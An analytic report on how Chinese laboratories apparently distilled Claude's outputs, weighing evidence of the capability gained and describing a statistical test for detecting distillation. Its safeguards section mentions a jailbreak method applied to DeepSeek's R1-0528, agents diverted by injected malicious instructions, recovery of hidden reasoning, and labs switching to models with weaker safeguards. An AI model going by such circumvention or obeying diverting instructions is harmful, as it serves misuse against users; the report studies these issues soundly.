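*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes training data that matches Anthropic's list for MiniMax fairly well. The company builds coding tasks from changes to public projects in more than ten programming languages. It makes more tasks from the same changes by adding bugs, merging several changes into one large task, or asking the agent to write a test that would have caught the bug. It also turns questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow into tasks for an agent that types commands, then removes hints and drops tasks that are too easy.

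When the agent has to build a whole application, there are no ready-made tests, so a second agent starts the application, clicks its buttons, fills in its forms and judges how it looks. An application that doesn't start is rejected outright.

When generating these trajectories, MiniMax gives the agent long instructions from experts, such as to write a specification first or to avoid overused background designs. It then leaves some of those instructions out of training, so the student model learns to do these things without being told. A laboratory that collected Claude's trajectories this way would send Claude the same long instructions many times, the kind of repetition Anthropic described.

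MiniMax says it distils other models for part of its data. Its trajectories for web research, office work, financial analysis and slides come from "a rotating set of strong teacher models". It doesn't name them, so they could be its own models, open-weight ones, Claude or a mixture. The statement doesn't cover the coding trajectories, and MiniMax doesn't say which model wrote those, so its account neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's on the main point.

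The company varies the tools and instructions between runs so that the student doesn't depend on one set. Ahmad's experiment shows why this is worthwhile. The same student solved 57.1% of problems in several programming languages with one kind of agent software and 48.4% with another, where it often got stuck in loops. Varied tools would also make MiniMax's requests to a teacher look less uniform, and "tool use" would fairly describe those requests.

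MiniMax also trains for data analysis, an ability that Anthropic lists only for Moonshot. It makes checkable tasks by running financial tools, recording the results and then writing a question whose answer follows from them, so it already knows the answer the agent has to find.

### What Moonshot says about its own training

Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes tool-use training built largely on invented tools. The company collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, then created agents with different sets of tools and gave them tasks. Models simulated the users and the tools' results, and another model kept only the trajectories that met a rubric. For coding, Moonshot also ran the agents' code instead of relying only on simulation. Moonshot could have used Claude for almost any of these steps, but it does not mention Claude when describing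 them.

Moonshot's K2 models could read only text, but K2.5 also accepts images, as Willison noted in his blog post *Kimi K2.5* (27 January 2026). Moonshot continued K2's pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, according to its announcement on the Kimi website. Anthropic gave no dates for Moonshot's requests to Claude, but if they began in 2025, they may have coincided with this work.

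Claude's replies could have played only a small part in K2.5's vision training. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, the top of Lambert's range, all 3.4 million exchanges would total 85 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of the 15 trillion. Moonshot's report, also called *Kimi K2.5*, lists "zero-vision SFT" among its methods, a name that implies supervised fine-tuning without images. That stage would not have used Claude's answers about images, but they might have been useful for reinforcement learning, testing, or a later model.

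Computer use is a more natural fit, since He and colleagues found that Claude's data improved a student model's planning more than its visual perception. A laboratory could use pre-training to teach a model visual perception and Claude's trajectories, which are much harder to find on the public internet, to teach it planning.

The most distinctive feature of Moonshot's K2.5 is orchestration. The model can create up to 100 sub-agents and direct them in parallel through as many as 1,500 tool calls, which Moonshot says makes it up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. When asked for the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 fields, it creates an agent for each field and puts their findings into a spreadsheet. Moonshot trained it to do this through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for creating sub-agents and for solving the problem, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*.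 Yet Anthropic listed orchestration among the capabilities MiniMax sought, and not among those Moonshot sought. Moonshot may have developed the feature without Claude, or Anthropic may have counted its orchestration requests under "agentic reasoning and tool use".

### MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the process from data collection to the model's launch. Anthropic does not say when it closed the accounts or how much data MiniMax had collected by the time Anthropic first noticed.

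MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which takes little effort. The model name is normally one setting in each request, so a programmer can change it in minutes. MiniMax also needed resellers that offered the new model almost at once. If it was already rotating its teacher models, as it says it did for office tasks, it would have had everything else in place.

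MiniMax had good reason to hurry if it was collecting trajectories. A stronger teacher model succeeds at tasks its predecessor failed, and a laboratory has the fewest good examples for those hard tasks. MiniMax could rerun its stored tasks with the new model.

Anthropic does not explain the other half of the traffic. The new model may have cost more, or some resellers may not have had it yet. MiniMax may also have been comparing the two models, or using the old one for work that didn't need the best model, such as getting projects to run.

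Anthropic did not name the Claude or MiniMax model, but release dates narrow the possibilities. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) dates Claude Opus 4.5 to November 2025. Zhao and colleagues date Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025 and cite MiniMax's M2.1 as available by 23 December.

| New Claude model | MiniMax model released afterwards | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | M2 (October 2025) | About a month |
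| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | M2.1 (December 2025) | About a month |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | M2.5 (12 February 2026) | Nearly three months |
| Opus 4.6 (early February 2026) | M2.5 (12 February 2026) | About a week |
| Opus 4.6 (early February 2026) | M2.7 (18 March 2026) | About six weeks |

M2.7 fits poorly because Anthropic wrote on 23 February as though the launch had already happened. Opus 4.6 followed by M2.5 is possible, but MiniMax would have had only a week to collect trajectories from Opus 4.6, train on them and test the result.

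Opus 4.5 followed by M2.1 or M2.5 seems the best fit. The joint advisory places MiniMax's activity in late 2025 and mentions Claude Opus without a version number. It lists Sonnet 4 but not Sonnet 4.5, which counts slightly against the first row. This evidence is inconclusive because the advisory may be incomplete and Anthropic also released smaller models in these months.

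## How much of Claude's ability the laboratories' models gained

Estimates of what the laboratories gained from Claude range from "negligible" to the "core" of their progress. To settle the question, someone would have to train one of their models both with and without Claude's replies. No laboratory has published such a comparison.

### The case for a large gain

In February, Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It was defending export controls, and argued that without this explanation, Chinese progress would look like proof that the controls had failed. Anthropic's post includes counts of exchanges and lists of targets, but no scores for any Chinese model before and after training on Claude, so readers can't tell whether "in significant part" means a tenth of the progress or half of it.

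In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but give no figures. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek's V3 report says the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments.

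In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He wrote that they do "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

Some evidence supports the part about benchmarks. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks. On private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, the gap was 8 to 10 months. But a laboratory could produce the same pattern without distilling anything, by concentrating its own training on the kinds of problem in public tests. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he thinks Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks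 differently, which makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

According to Axios, Kratsios also argued that distillers build on "fragile foundations" because better defences could cut off their supply. That is a reason to doubt their future models, but a finished model keeps what it has already learned.

CNAS makes the fullest argument that distillation is worthwhile. It describes the laboratories as capable, well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market, and says that distilling without a benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is good evidence that the laboratories expected to gain something. They didn't need to expect much, though, because the data is cheap. The price comparison in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Lambert's February estimate for Moonshot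 and MiniMax together goes up to 400 billion tokens, which would cost between $1.6 million and $8 million at those prices. The Claude models of the time may have cost more, and resellers set their own prices. Even so, this is a small sum beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS gives for large training runs, so a modest improvement would have justified it.

CNAS's comparison of volumes is weaker. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens, and CNAS says the extracted tokens exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three laboratories. The claim is wrong for DeepSeek, whose February exchanges come to at most 3.75 billion tokens at Lambert's rate. An equal split of Lambert's total would give each laboratory 8 to 21 times as many tokens as Epoch AI estimated for R1. Excluding the repeated history in agents' requests,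 the two larger campaigns together may have produced only about one and a half times the R1 figure.

CNAS also cites two Chinese insiders, neither of whom quantified the benefit of distillation. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread.

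CNAS points out that China has a relatively undeveloped industry for expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments, so its laboratories may have obtained from Claude things that American laboratories buy. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Xu (2026) likewise calls China's supposed data advantage a myth, after visiting most of the leading laboratories there, including the three that Anthropic accused. This would make Claude's replies more useful to them than to an American competitor. This may be changing, since Lambert reported in July that he was hearing more about an emerging Chinese data industry.

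### Lambert's case for a smaller gain

Lambert thought in February that DeepSeek's traffic was negligible, and that the data MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve their post-training but was not "a crucial factor". His main reason was that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.

He expected the benefits to be uneven, because a laboratory with no training pipeline for an ability can improve very quickly by copying the best model, while one with a good pipeline has less to gain. He also described distillation as a way to get more computing power, since Anthropic's chips generate the text and the laboratory can keep its own scarce chips for training. CNAS makes the same point, so he and CNAS disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

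The September counts contradict Lambert's description of DeepSeek as a light user. At his own rate of tokens per exchange, the July traffic alone comes to 121 to 303 billion tokens, about the amount he had called substantial for Moonshot and MiniMax. His prediction about V4 may still be right. US government testers were already evaluating V4 Pro in May, so the July data could have helped only later versions.

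The counts don't affect his argument about reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek's model must generate its own attempts whether the company has 150,000 exchanges with Claude or 150 million. But that requirement limits only what a laboratory can gain by having its model imitate Claude. Claude can also write the tasks and grade the attempts, and Anthropic reported in September that Chinese laboratories had used it for both. Some had also recovered its hidden reasoning, so an exchange in July may have been more useful than one in February.

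Lambert made a stronger claim after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, writing in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation contributed to K3 to a "relatively small degree" at most. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert credited Moonshot's own engineering, including design and training changes that Moonshot says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

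It is hard to infer that much from K3's strength, because a model that had learned a great deal from Claude might also score just below Claude. Lambert was also writing before Anthropic disclosed Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July, which overlap with the last months of K3's development.

US agencies claim that Fable 5 helped train K3, but the release dates limit how much it could have helped. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, only 37 days before K3. Moonshot could have used data from Fable 5 in the last weeks of post-training, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of its pre-training must have been done before Fable 5 was available.

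Moonshot's next model, from October, fits Lambert's emphasis on reinforcement learning. It uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot says it spent substantially more computing power on reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Claude could have supplied some of the tasks or grades, but Moonshot would still have had to generate the model's attempts itself.

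### A strong model trained without distillation

Microsoft chose not to distil other companies' models when it trained its own reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* states the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". Microsoft concedes that distillation is faster, but argues that the resulting abilities lack the steerability and robustness a model needs for prolonged reinforcement learning.

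Microsoft pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written material and tried to remove AI-generated text. It then began reinforcement learning without giving the model any example reasoning to imitate. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. Microsoft describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests.

High scores alone are therefore not evidence of distillation. But Microsoft pre-trained its model on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which US export controls keep from Chinese laboratories. The model's success is weak evidence of what DeepSeek or MiniMax could have achieved without Claude on the hardware they had.

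The scores also don't test Microsoft's claim about robustness. Testing it would require a second version of the model, with distilled reasoning at the start and the same reinforcement learning afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen3 started from another model's reasoning and then improved a great deal through reinforcement learning, but its reported run lasted 170 steps, while Microsoft's lasted thousands. Alibaba's run could have been too short to show a weakness that appears only in long runs.

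### What Anthropic found in its own experiments

Anthropic said in a September report that its own research had found "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning, from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The report doesn't name the teacher or student models or give the number of exchanges or any scores. The campaigns it describes ranged from 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, so the research could have used fewer than 400,000 exchanges or many millions.

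Open experiments have produced large gains from a few thousand examples, so the claim is still easy to believe, but most of them used small students that started well behind their teachers. The Nvidia team's student, which Alibaba had already trained for coding, gained only about 10 points from more than 200,000 trajectories. Kimi and DeepSeek's main models are far stronger than any of these students, so they probably have less to gain from the same data. The labs' gains can't be calculated from the full-trace and summary scores that Anthropic published in October either, because the starting score is missing.

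The September report is no more detailed about Anthropic's other finding, that a student model can gain dangerous abilities from exchanges that barely mention biology or hacking. To show that Claude's data caused the gain, Anthropic would have to report how the student performed before training and after training on an equal amount of reasoning from an open-weight model. If both kinds of data had the same effect, blocking access to Claude would do little to prevent the gain.

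Gains of this kind are hard to trace even when the data concerns hacking, as with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu released the model after the campaign in which Claude Opus 4.6 mainly graded another American model's solutions to hacking challenges. Anthropic's testers later tried several models on 100 tasks that involve exploiting a program's flaws. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did so.

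The ability appeared in the first GLM model after the distillation campaign, which suggests a connection. But Zhipu can't simply have copied it from Opus 4.6, which failed every time. GLM-5.3 may have learned it from the other American model or through its own practice, with Opus 4.6 helping to pick out good solutions.

### Whether Claude's safeguards carry over

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". The White House went further, saying distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

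A laboratory's model can lack Claude's safeguards without anyone removing them. Some of those safeguards are separate systems that block requests or ban accounts, and training on Claude's text can't reproduce them. A model trained on that text could learn Claude's refusals, but only from examples of them. A laboratory that asks for bug fixes will receive few refusals and will probably discard them along with other failed answers. Its model then learns to fix bugs but not when Claude would decline.

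Just Security cites academic and industry research suggesting that adversarial distillation can also erode the safety training a student model already had, while leaving the model highly capable.

Tests of DeepSeek's models are consistent with this. In September 2025, CAISI, a US government centre, used a common method of getting round safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528 and several American models. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

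DeepSeek released R1-0528 during the period when the US agencies say it was drawing on Claude and GPT. If the model learned from them, it didn't learn their resistance to misuse. But the test can't show that distillation caused the weakness, because a laboratory that had never used an American model could get the same result if it had done little safety training.

According to Maier, Moonshot reported that it had measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and reduced it as a safeguard before releasing the weights. Nobody outside Moonshot could check this when the company announced it. The approach makes sense for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing, while restoring a missing ability should take more work.

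Safeguards can also affect what a distiller collects. Anthropic says that Fable's protections against hacking requests made Zhipu's attempts to distil it less effective. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. So Fable's safeguards seem to have kept GLM-5.3 from gaining some of Fable's hacking ability, even though the safeguards themselves would not have carried over.

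### What the performance gap can show

The best Chinese models are close behind Claude, as we would expect if distillation were very effective. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

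| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

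These figures depend on which release date and index are used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and using that date would cut its gap at release from 64 days to 52. At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

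Even an exact figure for the gap wouldn't reveal the effect of distillation, because nobody can observe how far behind K3.1 Pro would have been without Claude. Raschka observed a gap of three months. If it would otherwise have been four months, distillation saved Moonshot about a month, but if it would have been a year, distillation saved nine months.

Too many other things also affect the gap. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown and American. The homegrown sources are domestic chips, talent and data. The American ones include distillation, smuggled chips, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. The paper singles out distillation because it plausibly has a significant influence and is relatively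 easy to stop, which is more a policy argument than a measurement.

The table gives another reason for caution. Llama 3.1 was closer to the frontier at release than R1 or K3, and its developer, Meta, is not one of the accused companies and had no shortage of chips. Amazon's Ergo was much further behind than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, but the two companies differ in many ways besides their possible use of Claude.

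The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is equally ambiguous. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if coding ability is easier to extract, but a decision to spend limited computing power on abilities that customers pay for could also explain it.

Anthropic reports a sharp fall in harvesting, so the performance of later Chinese models might reveal more. If these models depended heavily on Claude, they should fall further behind once the laboratories use up their stored data. A widening gap would be suggestive at best, because the laboratories could turn to other American models, and chip supplies and release schedules will also change.

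### Training with and without the data

CNAS explains that outsiders can't measure the gain by training a laboratory's actual model once with Claude's replies and once without. They don't have the laboratory's starting model or its private training data, and the distilled exchanges are scattered across the companies that host American models. The two runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI expects the cost to pass $1 billion by 2027.

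A laboratory can run the comparison on smaller models, and Microsoft describes a good way to express the result. When Microsoft considers a change to its data or design, it first trains baseline models of several sizes and fits a curve to their losses:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss on test material, C is the compute used in training, and A, α and E are constants chosen to fit the results. Microsoft then calculates how many times as much compute the baseline would need to match the changed model, and calls this ratio the efficiency gain.

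Suppose A and E are both 1 and α is 0.1 (the numbers are invented). A baseline model given one unit of training has a loss of 2. If adding Claude's replies lowers the loss to 1.95 with the same amount of training, the baseline would need (1/0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 1.67 units to reach that loss. The replies would be equivalent to 67% more training. Microsoft uses the method for pre-training, but a similar curve fitted to test scores could work for post-training.

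Microsoft tests several model sizes because the benefit of a new dataset often shrinks as the training budget grows. If distillation follows the same pattern, a gain measured on a model with a few billion parameters may largely disappear in one with trillions, which makes it hard to judge K3 or V4 from the open experiments.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have probably made comparisons like this themselves, since a developer needs to decide whether new data is worth including. Those results would be the best evidence, but publishing them would mean admitting to the campaigns.

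Anthropic has not yet quantified its claim, but it could also estimate the gain fairly closely if it kept the exchanges it traced to MiniMax. It could train one of MiniMax's earlier open-weight models on them and measure the change. A second run using replies from an open-weight model would show how much of the change was due to Claude in particular. The experiment would not account for MiniMax's filtering, its later reinforcement learning, or any exchanges that went through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promise customers that model developers won't see their requests.

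The answer would also depend on what the laboratory used Claude for. CNAS warns that grading attempts at problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve may have a very different effect from grading attempts at problems that take 10 million, so a result from 2026 might not hold for the next generation of models.

### Testing whether a model was distilled

Testers can look for statistical signs that a model was trained on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) describes a test that compares a suspect model with "shadow models" whose training history the tester knows. Half of the shadow models are trained on the teacher's written-out reasoning, and the other half on reference answers to the same questions.

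The tester then shows each model the teacher's reasoning and records how well the model predicts it, token by token. A model that trained on the teacher's text should usually assign it a higher probability. Some questions are easy for every model, so the test compares the suspect with both groups on each question separately:

λ = log (probability of the suspect's score among distilled shadows / probability of that score among independent shadows)

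Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distilled shadow models have an average log-probability per token of −0.8 on one question and the independent ones −1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. A suspect that scores −0.85 is closer to the distilled group. If both distributions are normal, λ is (0.15² − 0.05²)/(2 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.11, so the score is only about 12% more likely for a distilled model. One such question is almost no evidence, but over 500 like it λ adds up to about 56, which is very strong evidence if the questions are independent.

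Real questions aren't independent, so Chen and Du don't take the total at face value. They rank it among the totals of the independent shadows:

p = (1 + number of independent shadows that score at least as high) / (number of independent shadows + 1)

With 50 independent shadows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

The experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the starting point for the suspects and shadows, 500 questions, and 50 shadows of each kind. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of independent cases, a single question identified fewer than 10% of the distilled ones. With the evidence from all 500 questions combined, the test identified every distilled suspect and cleared every independent one. It also identified suspects trained on reworded reasoning, although their scores were closer to those of independent models. The check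 on reworded reasoning used only 20 shadows of each kind, so its smallest possible p-value was about 0.05.

The perfect result comes from an easy setting. The suspects and shadows went through the same training, the test questions came from the suspects' training data, and none of the independent models learned from a different teacher's reasoning. An investigation of Kimi or DeepSeek would need to distinguish a model trained on Claude from one trained on GPT or on its own reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show that the test can do this.

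Anthropic would meet some of the conditions. It may have the prompts that the laboratories sent, and anyone can compute a model's token probabilities if its weights are open. But Anthropic would have to guess each laboratory's training methods and then train dozens of shadow models, which would be expensive for a model the size of K3. It would also have to allow for Claude's text on the public internet, which a laboratory can collect without opening an account.

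A positive result would show that a model had probably trained on Claude's text, but not that the training had improved it, since a small amount of Claude's writing might leave a detectable trace without having that effect. The test could also be negative for a model that had gained a great deal, if the laboratory had used Claude only to grade the model's attempts and so had trained it on none of Claude's prose.
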